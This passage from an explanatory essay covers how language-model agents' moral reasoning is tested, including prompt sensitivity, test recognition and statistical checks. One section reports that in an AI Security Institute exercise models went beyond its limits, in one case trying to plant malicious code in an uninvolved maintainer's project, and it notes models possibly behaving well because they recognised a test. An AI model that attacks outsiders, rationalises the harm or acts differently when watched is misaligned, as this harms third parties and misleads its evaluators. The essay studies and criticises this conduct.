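| Ben is the one in severe pain, with the beds unchanged | Ben gets the dose | Ana gets the dose |
| Ben is the one in severe pain, and the patients swap beds | Ben gets the dose | Ben gets the dose |

The robots behave differently only when the researcher changes one detail and not the other. If a test changed the severe pain and the beds together, the robot that responds to beds would get a perfect score.

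Nobody thinks a bed number matters morally, but other details are harder to classify. Some people would give the dose to a child before an adult in equal pain, and others would not. The test's designer has to decide whether age is relevant, so their moral views can influence the test here too. Haas and colleagues recognise this difficulty, noting that moral decisions depend on many moral and non-moral considerations that vary with the context, and that a model used worldwide will meet people with different moral views.

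Most existing tests do not examine how an agent reasons about moral questions. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) and found that they concentrate on whether models reach the same verdicts as people. Many tests are adapted from psychological questionnaires written for humans. *Language Model Moral Competence*, a review by the Australian research group MINT Lab, says that the tests define competence differently and so lead to different conclusions about what models can do.

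In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) criticise tests that point out the morally important facts in advance. They also want to know whether a model notices when it needs more information. The robot nurse, for example, should find out whether Ana is allergic to the drug. The paper divides moral competence into five skills: picking out the relevant features of a case, weighing them, explaining why they matter, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising what information is missing.

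Kilov and colleagues compared six language models with people in two experiments. With existing moral stories, the models generally did better than people who had no training in ethics. For the other experiment, they wrote new stories that buried the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and several models did significantly worse than people. The contrast suggests that the existing stories had made the task easier by leaving out irrelevant facts. Newer models may be better at finding the relevant facts, but a test that uses only stories without irrelevant ones would not show it.

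Another approach is to grade the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 morally ambiguous scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria for good reasoning about them, such as identifying a particular consideration or weighing a trade-off. Scale AI, a company involved in the benchmark, reports that models' results were only weakly related to their performance in mathematics and coding, so moral reasoning does not seem to come automatically with general ability. Grading can catch a bad argument behind a correct verdict, but only if the model wrote the argument down. The robot nurse could write that the worst suffering should be relieved first and still choose by bed number. Changing the details of a scenario is the better test because it does not rely on the agent's own account.

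### Judging an attack harmful and attacking anyway

The competence tests described above elicit language models' opinions, which can be a poor guide to what the models will do. An investigation published in October 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, shows this. It concerned an incident AISI had identified in July. AISI had given Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and the model also had access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating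 alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) states that the attack caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the moment before the attack in a simulation. They started from the model's summary of its work so far and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They let the model continue its task for up to 50 turns in some runs and asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise in others.

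The additions changed the model's answers but not its actions. With about four of them, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but even with all 16 it attacked in every run. Adding this information is like changing which patient is in severe pain, because whether a real person will suffer is plainly relevant.

Järviniemi and colleagues also added a section telling the model not to attack. It then attacked in only three of 25 runs. That is still alarming, but the direct prohibition had a large effect, while information about a victim had none. The model seems to have responded more to the instruction than to the reason for it.

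It is less certain that the model knew the attack was wrong while carrying it out. During the task it often stated that the maintainer was simulated, so it may have made one judgement while working and another when questioned. Its arguments that the maintainer was simulated were often bad. For example, it found a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument, and every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They regard this as evidence of motivated reasoning, in which the goal of finishing the task influences the model's conclusions.

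In many other runs, the model did not consider the question at all. Explicit reasoning about harm appeared in 11% to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack, depending on the model. A researcher who asks "Would this harm a real person?" may therefore be introducing a consideration that was missing during the task.

Other models had the same problem as Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in conditions where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

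The researchers also put eight models through 100 simulated exercises, each with an opportunity to attack an outsider:

| Model | Runs in which it attempted the attack | Main reason it gave when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
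| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the exercise |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attempted the attack, but GPT-5.5 sometimes developed and tested one, which Opus 5.5 never did. According to its written reasoning, GPT-5.5 held back mainly because of practical obstacles, so it might go further where attacking was easier. The models' stated reasons are weaker evidence than the attack rates because they come from the models' own written reasoning. Some of the newer models may also have behaved well because they recognised the test.

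Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model's training in good conduct may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they lack the information about its training to confirm this. An experimenter has to test both a language model's answers and its actions. Wiegel's agents are less prone to a gap between the two. The beliefset that stores a moral rule can also determine whether a plan may run, so an agent's answers and actions depend on the same stored rule, provided that the programmer connected them.

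### Could a machine act for moral reasons at all?

Some philosophers would remain unconvinced even if an agent passed every one of these tests. In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued against autonomous weapons on the ground that machines cannot make moral decisions as people do. Part of their case is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules for a machine to follow. This has lost some of its force, because language models do not work from such a list. Their other argument applies however well a machine performs:

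1. To act for a reason, an agent needs certain attitudes. On one view, these are a belief and a desire that together lead to the action. On another, the agent has to regard some fact as counting in favour of the action.
2. Machines have no beliefs or desires, and cannot regard anything as counting in favour of an action.
3. Machines therefore cannot act for reasons, and so cannot act for the right ones.

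Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compare an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier who attacks only legitimate targets but is indifferent to the people he kills. Many people would still object to sending him into battle. If they object because he does not act for moral reasons, the same objection applies to the weapon.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in producing behaviour, so machines can have beliefs and desires. If readings from Ana's monitor put the robot nurse into a state that, together with its goal of relieving pain, leads it to give her the dose, that state is its belief that she is in pain. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* cites a similar view from Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz, who hold that a robot able to gather information and use it to pursue its goals would display choice and intentional action.

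If a belief is defined by its functional role, even a thermostat might seem to have beliefs, since it has a state that depends on the temperature and, together with its setting, turns on the heating. A functionalist can answer that a real belief has a much richer role. A person who believes that Ana is in pain can give up the belief if the monitor turns out to be faulty, or use it to decide whether to call a doctor or cancel Ana's physiotherapy. The essay in The Gradient similarly predicts that future robots will revise their own beliefs and values and learn from experience. Critics can reply that such a robot still wouldn't care about Ana, because caring requires feelings or consciousness.

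An experimenter can use tests of this kind to establish which facts make a difference to a decision. If the robot gives the dose to the patient in severe pain each time the patients swap beds, the experimenter can report that its choice depended on the pain and not on the bed. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could accept this and still deny that the pain was the robot's reason. More tests will not end the dispute, because both sides can agree about everything the robot would do and still disagree about whether acting for a reason requires more than that.

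For an experiment about a moral theory, this dependence is usually enough, because functional equivalence concerns only the role each part of the program plays. It would not show that the robot deserves praise or blame. A negative result is easier to interpret. If changing who is in pain never changes what the robot does, the robot is not acting because of anyone's pain, whichever side is right about machines.

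## Checking what a simulation shows

Swapping the robot nurse's patients shows what one agent's decisions depend on. An experimenter who wants to draw conclusions about a moral theory also has to check whether the program represents that theory, and whether the result would hold with a different translation of the theory into code, a different experimenter, or another run.

### Where is the moral choice?

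The first check is whether the program and the theory are functionally equivalent, meaning that they match in role, as Wiegel required in the voting experiment. Whatever represents the moral choice in the program should have all the relevant properties of that choice and no others.

How much detail the program needs depends on the question. In Wiegel's example, a researcher studying human behaviour in general can treat hearing as a single ability, but one who wants to know what hearing is has to model the ear and parts of the brain. Similarly, an experiment on who may see a medical file can store consent as a yes or no for each fact and recipient. That would be too crude for an experiment on whether consent is valid, because the program could not record that a relative had pressed the patient to sign.

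A language-model agent may make a choice because its instructions steered it that way. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025; latest version September 2026) audits 576 language-model simulations from 350 papers. The auditors used six models to check whether the instructions steered the agents unnecessarily, and the models flagged about half of the simulations on average. Their ratings agreed only moderately with those of human judges, so the exact share is uncertain. In one clear case, a study of fake news instructed its agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. When the auditors deleted this instruction, the share of agents who believed the fake news fell from 56% to 33%.

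Steering the agents in a simulation is sometimes acceptable. Zhou and colleagues told their simulated hunter-gatherers whom to care about, but the instructions did not determine which moral type would last. The same agents could not show whether people naturally favour their relatives, because they were told whom to care about.

### Would another framework rank the theories differently?

The intermediate framework, such as game theory or the BDI model, can also affect the result. Wiegel compares frameworks by applying them to the same theory and the same case:

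- They are strongly neutral if they give the same results.
- They are weakly neutral if the numbers differ but the order or tendency is the same.
- They are biased if their results contradict each other.

Suppose a volunteer has promised to drive a neighbour to physiotherapy on ten mornings, and each trip is worth 10 units of welfare. On two of those mornings, somebody else needs a lift more urgently, and driving that person instead would be worth 15. Under one theory the volunteer should always keep the promise, while under a rival theory the volunteer should do whatever produces the most welfare that morning.

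In a simple game-theoretic model, the volunteer knows all the payoffs. In a BDI model, the volunteer acts on beliefs, which can be false. Suppose a misleading message sometimes makes an ordinary request look urgent, when that lift is really worth only 5. The totals are then:

| Model | Always keep the promise | Maximise welfare each morning |
|---|---|---|
| Game theory, payoffs known | 100 | 110 |
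| BDI, no misleading messages | 100 | 110 |
| BDI, one misleading message | 100 | 105 |
| BDI, three misleading messages | 100 | 95 |

The two frameworks are strongly neutral when the messages are accurate. With one misleading message, they are weakly neutral, because maximising still does better. With three misleading messages, they are biased, because the game favours maximising while the BDI model favours keeping the promise.

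When this happens, Wiegel advises looking for an assumption that a framework shares with the theory it favours and asking whether it is sound. Here, the game assumes that the volunteer knows the payoffs, which the maximising theory needs to work well. The bias comes from these particular models, since game theorists can also model players with incomplete information and a BDI programmer can give an agent perfect beliefs.

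Agreement between frameworks is reassuring only if they do not share a mistake. Both models of the volunteer ignore the neighbour's loss of trust after being let down, and a third framework that left it out would agree with them because of the same omission. Wiegel's voting experiment mixes elements of game theory and the BDI model, so it cannot show whether either alone would have given the same result.

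### Who can repeat the experiment?

Wiegel distinguishes six forms of repetition, according to who repeats the experiment and what they change. A different technique might be a new program or, more drastically, interviews with people. Each form can reveal something different:

| What changes | Repeated by the original experimenter | Repeated by somebody else |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Whether the result was a fluke | Whether the published description is complete |
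| The technique | Mistakes in the program | Mistakes the original experimenter would make again |
| The framework | Assumptions built into the framework | Assumptions in the original reading of the theory |

He thinks all experimenters should repeat their own work in a different framework, partly because this forces them to reformulate the theory twice. In 2007, he knew of no case in this field where anyone other than the original experimenter had repeated an experiment in any of the three ways.

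When repeating a simulation would take too many resources, he recommends a protocol that records every step, setting and modelling decision, so that outsiders can check the work without redoing it. Even a partial record helps. For example, the scores he printed for the voting experiment show that the agents and the vote count probably used different majorities.

*The PIMMUR Principles* describes independent reproductions of five language-model simulations, with changes to their instructions or design. The original effect became weaker in four of them, including the fake-news study, and held up in the fifth, which was about how social networks grow. The auditors chose experiments that already broke at least one of the paper's rules, so four out of five is not an estimate of how many simulations would fail in general.

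### When the wording is part of the framework

An experimenter can read the rule that a JACK program uses to turn beliefs into a choice. In a language-model agent, the model supplies that rule and the wording of the prompt affects it. The model and the prompt are therefore both part of the framework, and the experimenter has to vary them to find out whether a result is neutral.

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied the format of the instructions given to agents in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The instructions always described a strategic player who wants the highest payoff, but presented this as a paragraph, a bulleted list or a table. When two GPT-5.2 agents played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the bulleted version than with the paragraph. The researchers ran each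 version 30 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Against an opponent that always cooperates, a player gets 3 points for cooperating and 5 for defecting, so the largest possible difference is 2 points per round. Agents with the table earned 2.00 points more per round than agents with the paragraph. The agents with the table must therefore have defected practically every time and those with the paragraph cooperated practically every time, although both had instructions to maximise their payoff.

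The effect also depended on the model. The gap was 76 points in GPT-5.2, about 77 in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek V3.2. A researcher who tested only DeepSeek would have concluded that the format made little difference. Presenting the history of play differently mattered less, usually changing cooperation by less than 10 points.

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that are relevant to a study's claim from those that are not. Describing the game in moral terms increased cooperation. This is a reasonable effect of a moral description, and it limits the conclusion to certain situations. A result that depends on the use of bullet points is more likely to be an artefact. They accept that nobody can test every variation, and ask researchers to do more checks the more they claim.

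In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed how 35 studies had validated their simulations and found that such checks were rare. Fifteen studies relied entirely on subjective judgements, such as whether the agents seemed believable, and some studies asked a language model to judge. Most ran the simulation only once, and none adequately tested how sensitive the results were to its settings.

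Larooij and Törnberg also found that comparisons with real data often tested the wrong thing. Some researchers wanted to know how a social media platform's design affects its users, but checked whether the simulated posts were written like real ones. In a moral simulation, lifelike conversation would also be weak evidence that agents keep their promises for the reasons a theory gives.

Their search ended in March 2025, and some later studies are more careful. Zhou and colleagues repeated their runs and tested two rewordings of their prompts. With the new wordings, another model identified the agents' moral types from their actions 86% to 87% of the time, compared with 89% for the original. The agents evidently still acted according to their types, but this doesn't show that the same types would survive under the new wordings.

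### Games the model already knows

The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks, so a language model may have learned how people are supposed to play it. The PIMMUR audit tested whether six recent models could identify each simulation's purpose from its instructions. They succeeded in 65% of cases overall, 84% for strategic games and social dilemmas, and 95% for games about dividing money. The rate was only 25% for open-ended societies, though that figure comes from ten simulations.

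An earlier pilot with older models had a recognition rate of 51%. The auditors conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 papers, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

It is less clear whether recognising the experiment explains the results. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, criticised an experiment in which randomly paired agents earned points for choosing the same word, until the whole population settled on one. They showed the experiment's instructions to 14 models. Most identified a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move. The agents might therefore have been reproducing published findings rather than developing a convention of their own.

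Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, who ran the original experiments, answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that an agent cannot predict which word will win just from knowing the game. The models also assumed that they had a single partner, and if each pair had stuck to its first successful word, the population could not have agreed on one word. Small groups of agents that always used a different word could also overturn an established convention.

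This is a good defence of that experiment, but it depends on the words being interchangeable. Flint Ashery and colleagues concede that the problem may be serious for the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. When they informally questioned models, most gave the existing literature as the basis for their choices. Moral experiments often use games like this, with a familiar "fair" or "rational" answer.

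There is some evidence against pure memorisation even in the prisoner's dilemma. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models developed distinct styles of play and adapted to unfamiliar opponents, although they had presumably been trained on the same literature. They were therefore probably not all repeating one memorised answer, but each could still have been drawing on its training data.

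Hiding a game's name from a language model may do little to keep the model from recognizing the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) left out the name and any mention of prison but kept the payoffs. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that such disguises can conceal a game's structure, and suggest inventing new games. When testing a moral theory, it would help to choose a game in which the theory's recommended move differs from the textbook one.

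### When the agent recognises a test

An agent that recognises an experiment may also try to produce the result it thinks the researcher wants. The PIMMUR auditors repeated a study in which agents decided whether to be friends or enemies. The psychologist Fritz Heider's theory predicts that groups of three will settle into balanced patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. When the instructions listed everyone's relationships, agents often cited Heider's theory in their reasoning, and 61% of the groups were balanced. When agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, 34% were.

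The auditors also changed parts of the design separately. Letting the agents converse made almost no difference, giving them varied personalities reduced balance by 14 percentage points, and making the purpose harder to recognise reduced it by 26. These changes in balance are stronger evidence than the recognition rates, because a model that can name an experiment when asked may not recognise it while taking part.

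In moral experiments, the expected answer is usually the virtuous one, so agents that recognize the test could look better than they are. Some of the newer models in the UK AI Security Institute's study may have behaved well for this reason. An experimenter can compare an obvious version of a test with a disguised one. If the agents share their food only in the obvious version, the result is weak evidence of how they would treat each other elsewhere.

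### One agent copied many times

The agents in a simulation may all be copies of one model. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) classified 540 agents by how they used a resource. The same cooperative type included 92% of the Claude agents, 95% of the Nova agents and all the Llama agents. None was a free rider, whereas human groups usually contain some.

For 141 of the agents, taking a lot was the only way to stay solvent, and it left nobody else worse off. But none took the maximum, and between 22% and 32% of these agents became insolvent. Their restraint protected no one, so it looks more like a tendency of the models than a moral judgement. The comparison with people is only rough, because the human figures come from a different game and the researchers did not vary the agents' personalities.

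Other papers also report that simulated agents vary less than people. In *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), a simulation of trust and social networks, the agents' responses varied one-twentieth as much as those of real populations. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes agents as playing an "average persona". In one example, a model reproduced the numbers people chose most often, 33, 50 and 66, but picked other numbers much less often than people did.

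Most researchers try to make their agents different from one another. About 85% of the simulations in the PIMMUR audit met its standard for varied profiles. But a written profile may not be enough to make one model behave like many people.

Uniformity among the agents matters less in a simulation of what would happen if everyone followed the same theory, because the agents are supposed to be alike. But testing how many free riders a moral community can tolerate requires a population that includes some, so uniformity matters a great deal there, even if the population is large.

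### Six runs out of eight

Chance is the easiest threat to measure. In Zhou and colleagues' baseline setting, kin-focused agents survived in six of eight runs. The obvious estimate of their survival rate is 75%, but eight runs leave a wide margin of error. The simplest formula for a 95% interval gives 45% to 105%, which is impossible, so for small samples statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

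(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share (0.75), n is the number of runs (8), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

1. The denominator is 1 + 3.84/8 = 1.48.
2. The centre is (0.75 + 0.24) / 1.48 = 0.67.
3. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.0234 + 0.0150) / 1.48 = 0.26.
4. The interval runs from 0.67 − 0.26 to 0.67 + 0.26, or roughly 41% to 93%.

The true survival rate under these settings could therefore plausibly be below 50% or above 90%. Universal agents survived in four of the eight runs, which gives an interval of 22% to 78%. The two intervals overlap too much to tell from these runs which type survives more often.

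More runs would narrow the interval. If kin-focused agents survived in 60 of 80 runs, it would be between 65% and 83%. The runs have to be separate because agents in the same society affect each other, so one run with a thousand agents still gives only one result on which type survives.

Repeating the same program cannot correct a mistake in it or show what would happen with different wording. Eighty runs with the bulleted instructions in Ye and colleagues' experiment would measure the cooperation rate precisely, but only for those instructions. Dividing the runs among several wordings and models would be better. Zhou and colleagues partly did this, and kin-focused agents were the most successful type in 18 of 24 baseline runs across three models. If all three models share the same underlying rate, its 95% confidence interval is 55% to 88%.

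### Can any simulation support a moral theory?

Even if an experiment passes all these checks, the is-ought objection, which is closely related to Moore's, still applies. Without a moral premise, no description of what happens implies what anyone ought to do. In the last row of the volunteer example, keeping promises produced more welfare. To conclude that the volunteer ought to keep them, we must also assume that people should follow whichever theory produces more welfare.

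Wiegel replies that experiments can expose a theory's hidden assumptions and work out its implications, which only brings out what is already in the theory. He found that act utilitarianism did not specify what voters believe about each other, which is worth knowing whether or not the theory is correct.

Experiments can also test factual claims that a theory's supporters make. If a sound experiment showed that rule utilitarianism produced less utility than act utilitarianism, that would count against Harsanyi's argument, because he assumes that the better theory is the one that produces more utility. The result would not count against someone who favoured rules for a different reason.

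Wiegel goes further, holding that a theory that proves procedurally impossible to follow "cannot be a proper theory". The reasoning seems to be that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do, so a theory that requires the impossible must be wrong. This lets a fact rule out a duty, but it relies on the principle that "ought" implies "can", which no experiment could establish.

A program's failure is also weak evidence that a task is impossible. Danielson's conditional cooperators get stuck if each tries to simulate the other, but they can cooperate if they recognise each other's code. Some philosophers also treat a moral theory as a standard for judging actions rather than a procedure for choosing them. Such a utilitarian can say that the best action was right even if nobody could have worked out in time which action that was.

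The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* explains that philosophers may dismiss a theory for relying on abilities people don't have, but that people's failure to live up to a theory does not falsify it. If every agent in a simulation breaks its promises under pressure, promise-keeping may be too demanding, or the agents may be behaving badly. To count this result against a theory that requires promise-keeping, the experimenter has to show that the agents could not have kept their promises, not just that doing so was hard.

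### When survival stands in for moral worth

Wiegel's answer works best when rival theories agree on what counts as success. Act and rule utilitarians both want to maximise total utility, so total utility is a fair measure for comparing them. The same measure would be biased against a Kantian, who thinks some actions are wrong however much utility they produce. A measure of success can therefore be biased towards a theory, just as a framework can.

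An agent's own payoff is a poor measure of how morally it acts, even for utilitarians, because they count everyone's payoffs. When a selfish player exploits a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, its higher score shows only that exploitation benefits the exploiter.

Survival has the same problem as a measure of moral worth. In Zhou and colleagues' hunter-gatherer simulation, it would rank caring only about one's relatives as the best morality in a good year and among the worst in a famine. In DECIDE-SIM, the heaviest users of the forbidden power grid would count among the most moral agents.

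Zhou and colleagues warn readers not to treat the failures of moral agents as evidence that morality is bad for humans, partly because modern society is so different from a prehistoric one. They are less cautious when they say that their findings can support the view that morality is beneficial, although the same difference weakens that conclusion just as much.

Survival matters to a moral argument if the argument relies on it. A philosopher might defend concern for everyone by claiming that societies that practise it last longer. A well-tested simulation in which such societies die out would then be a reason to doubt that defence. But a philosopher who believes that people owe concern to everyone, whatever the consequences for themselves, could accept the same result without changing their mind.
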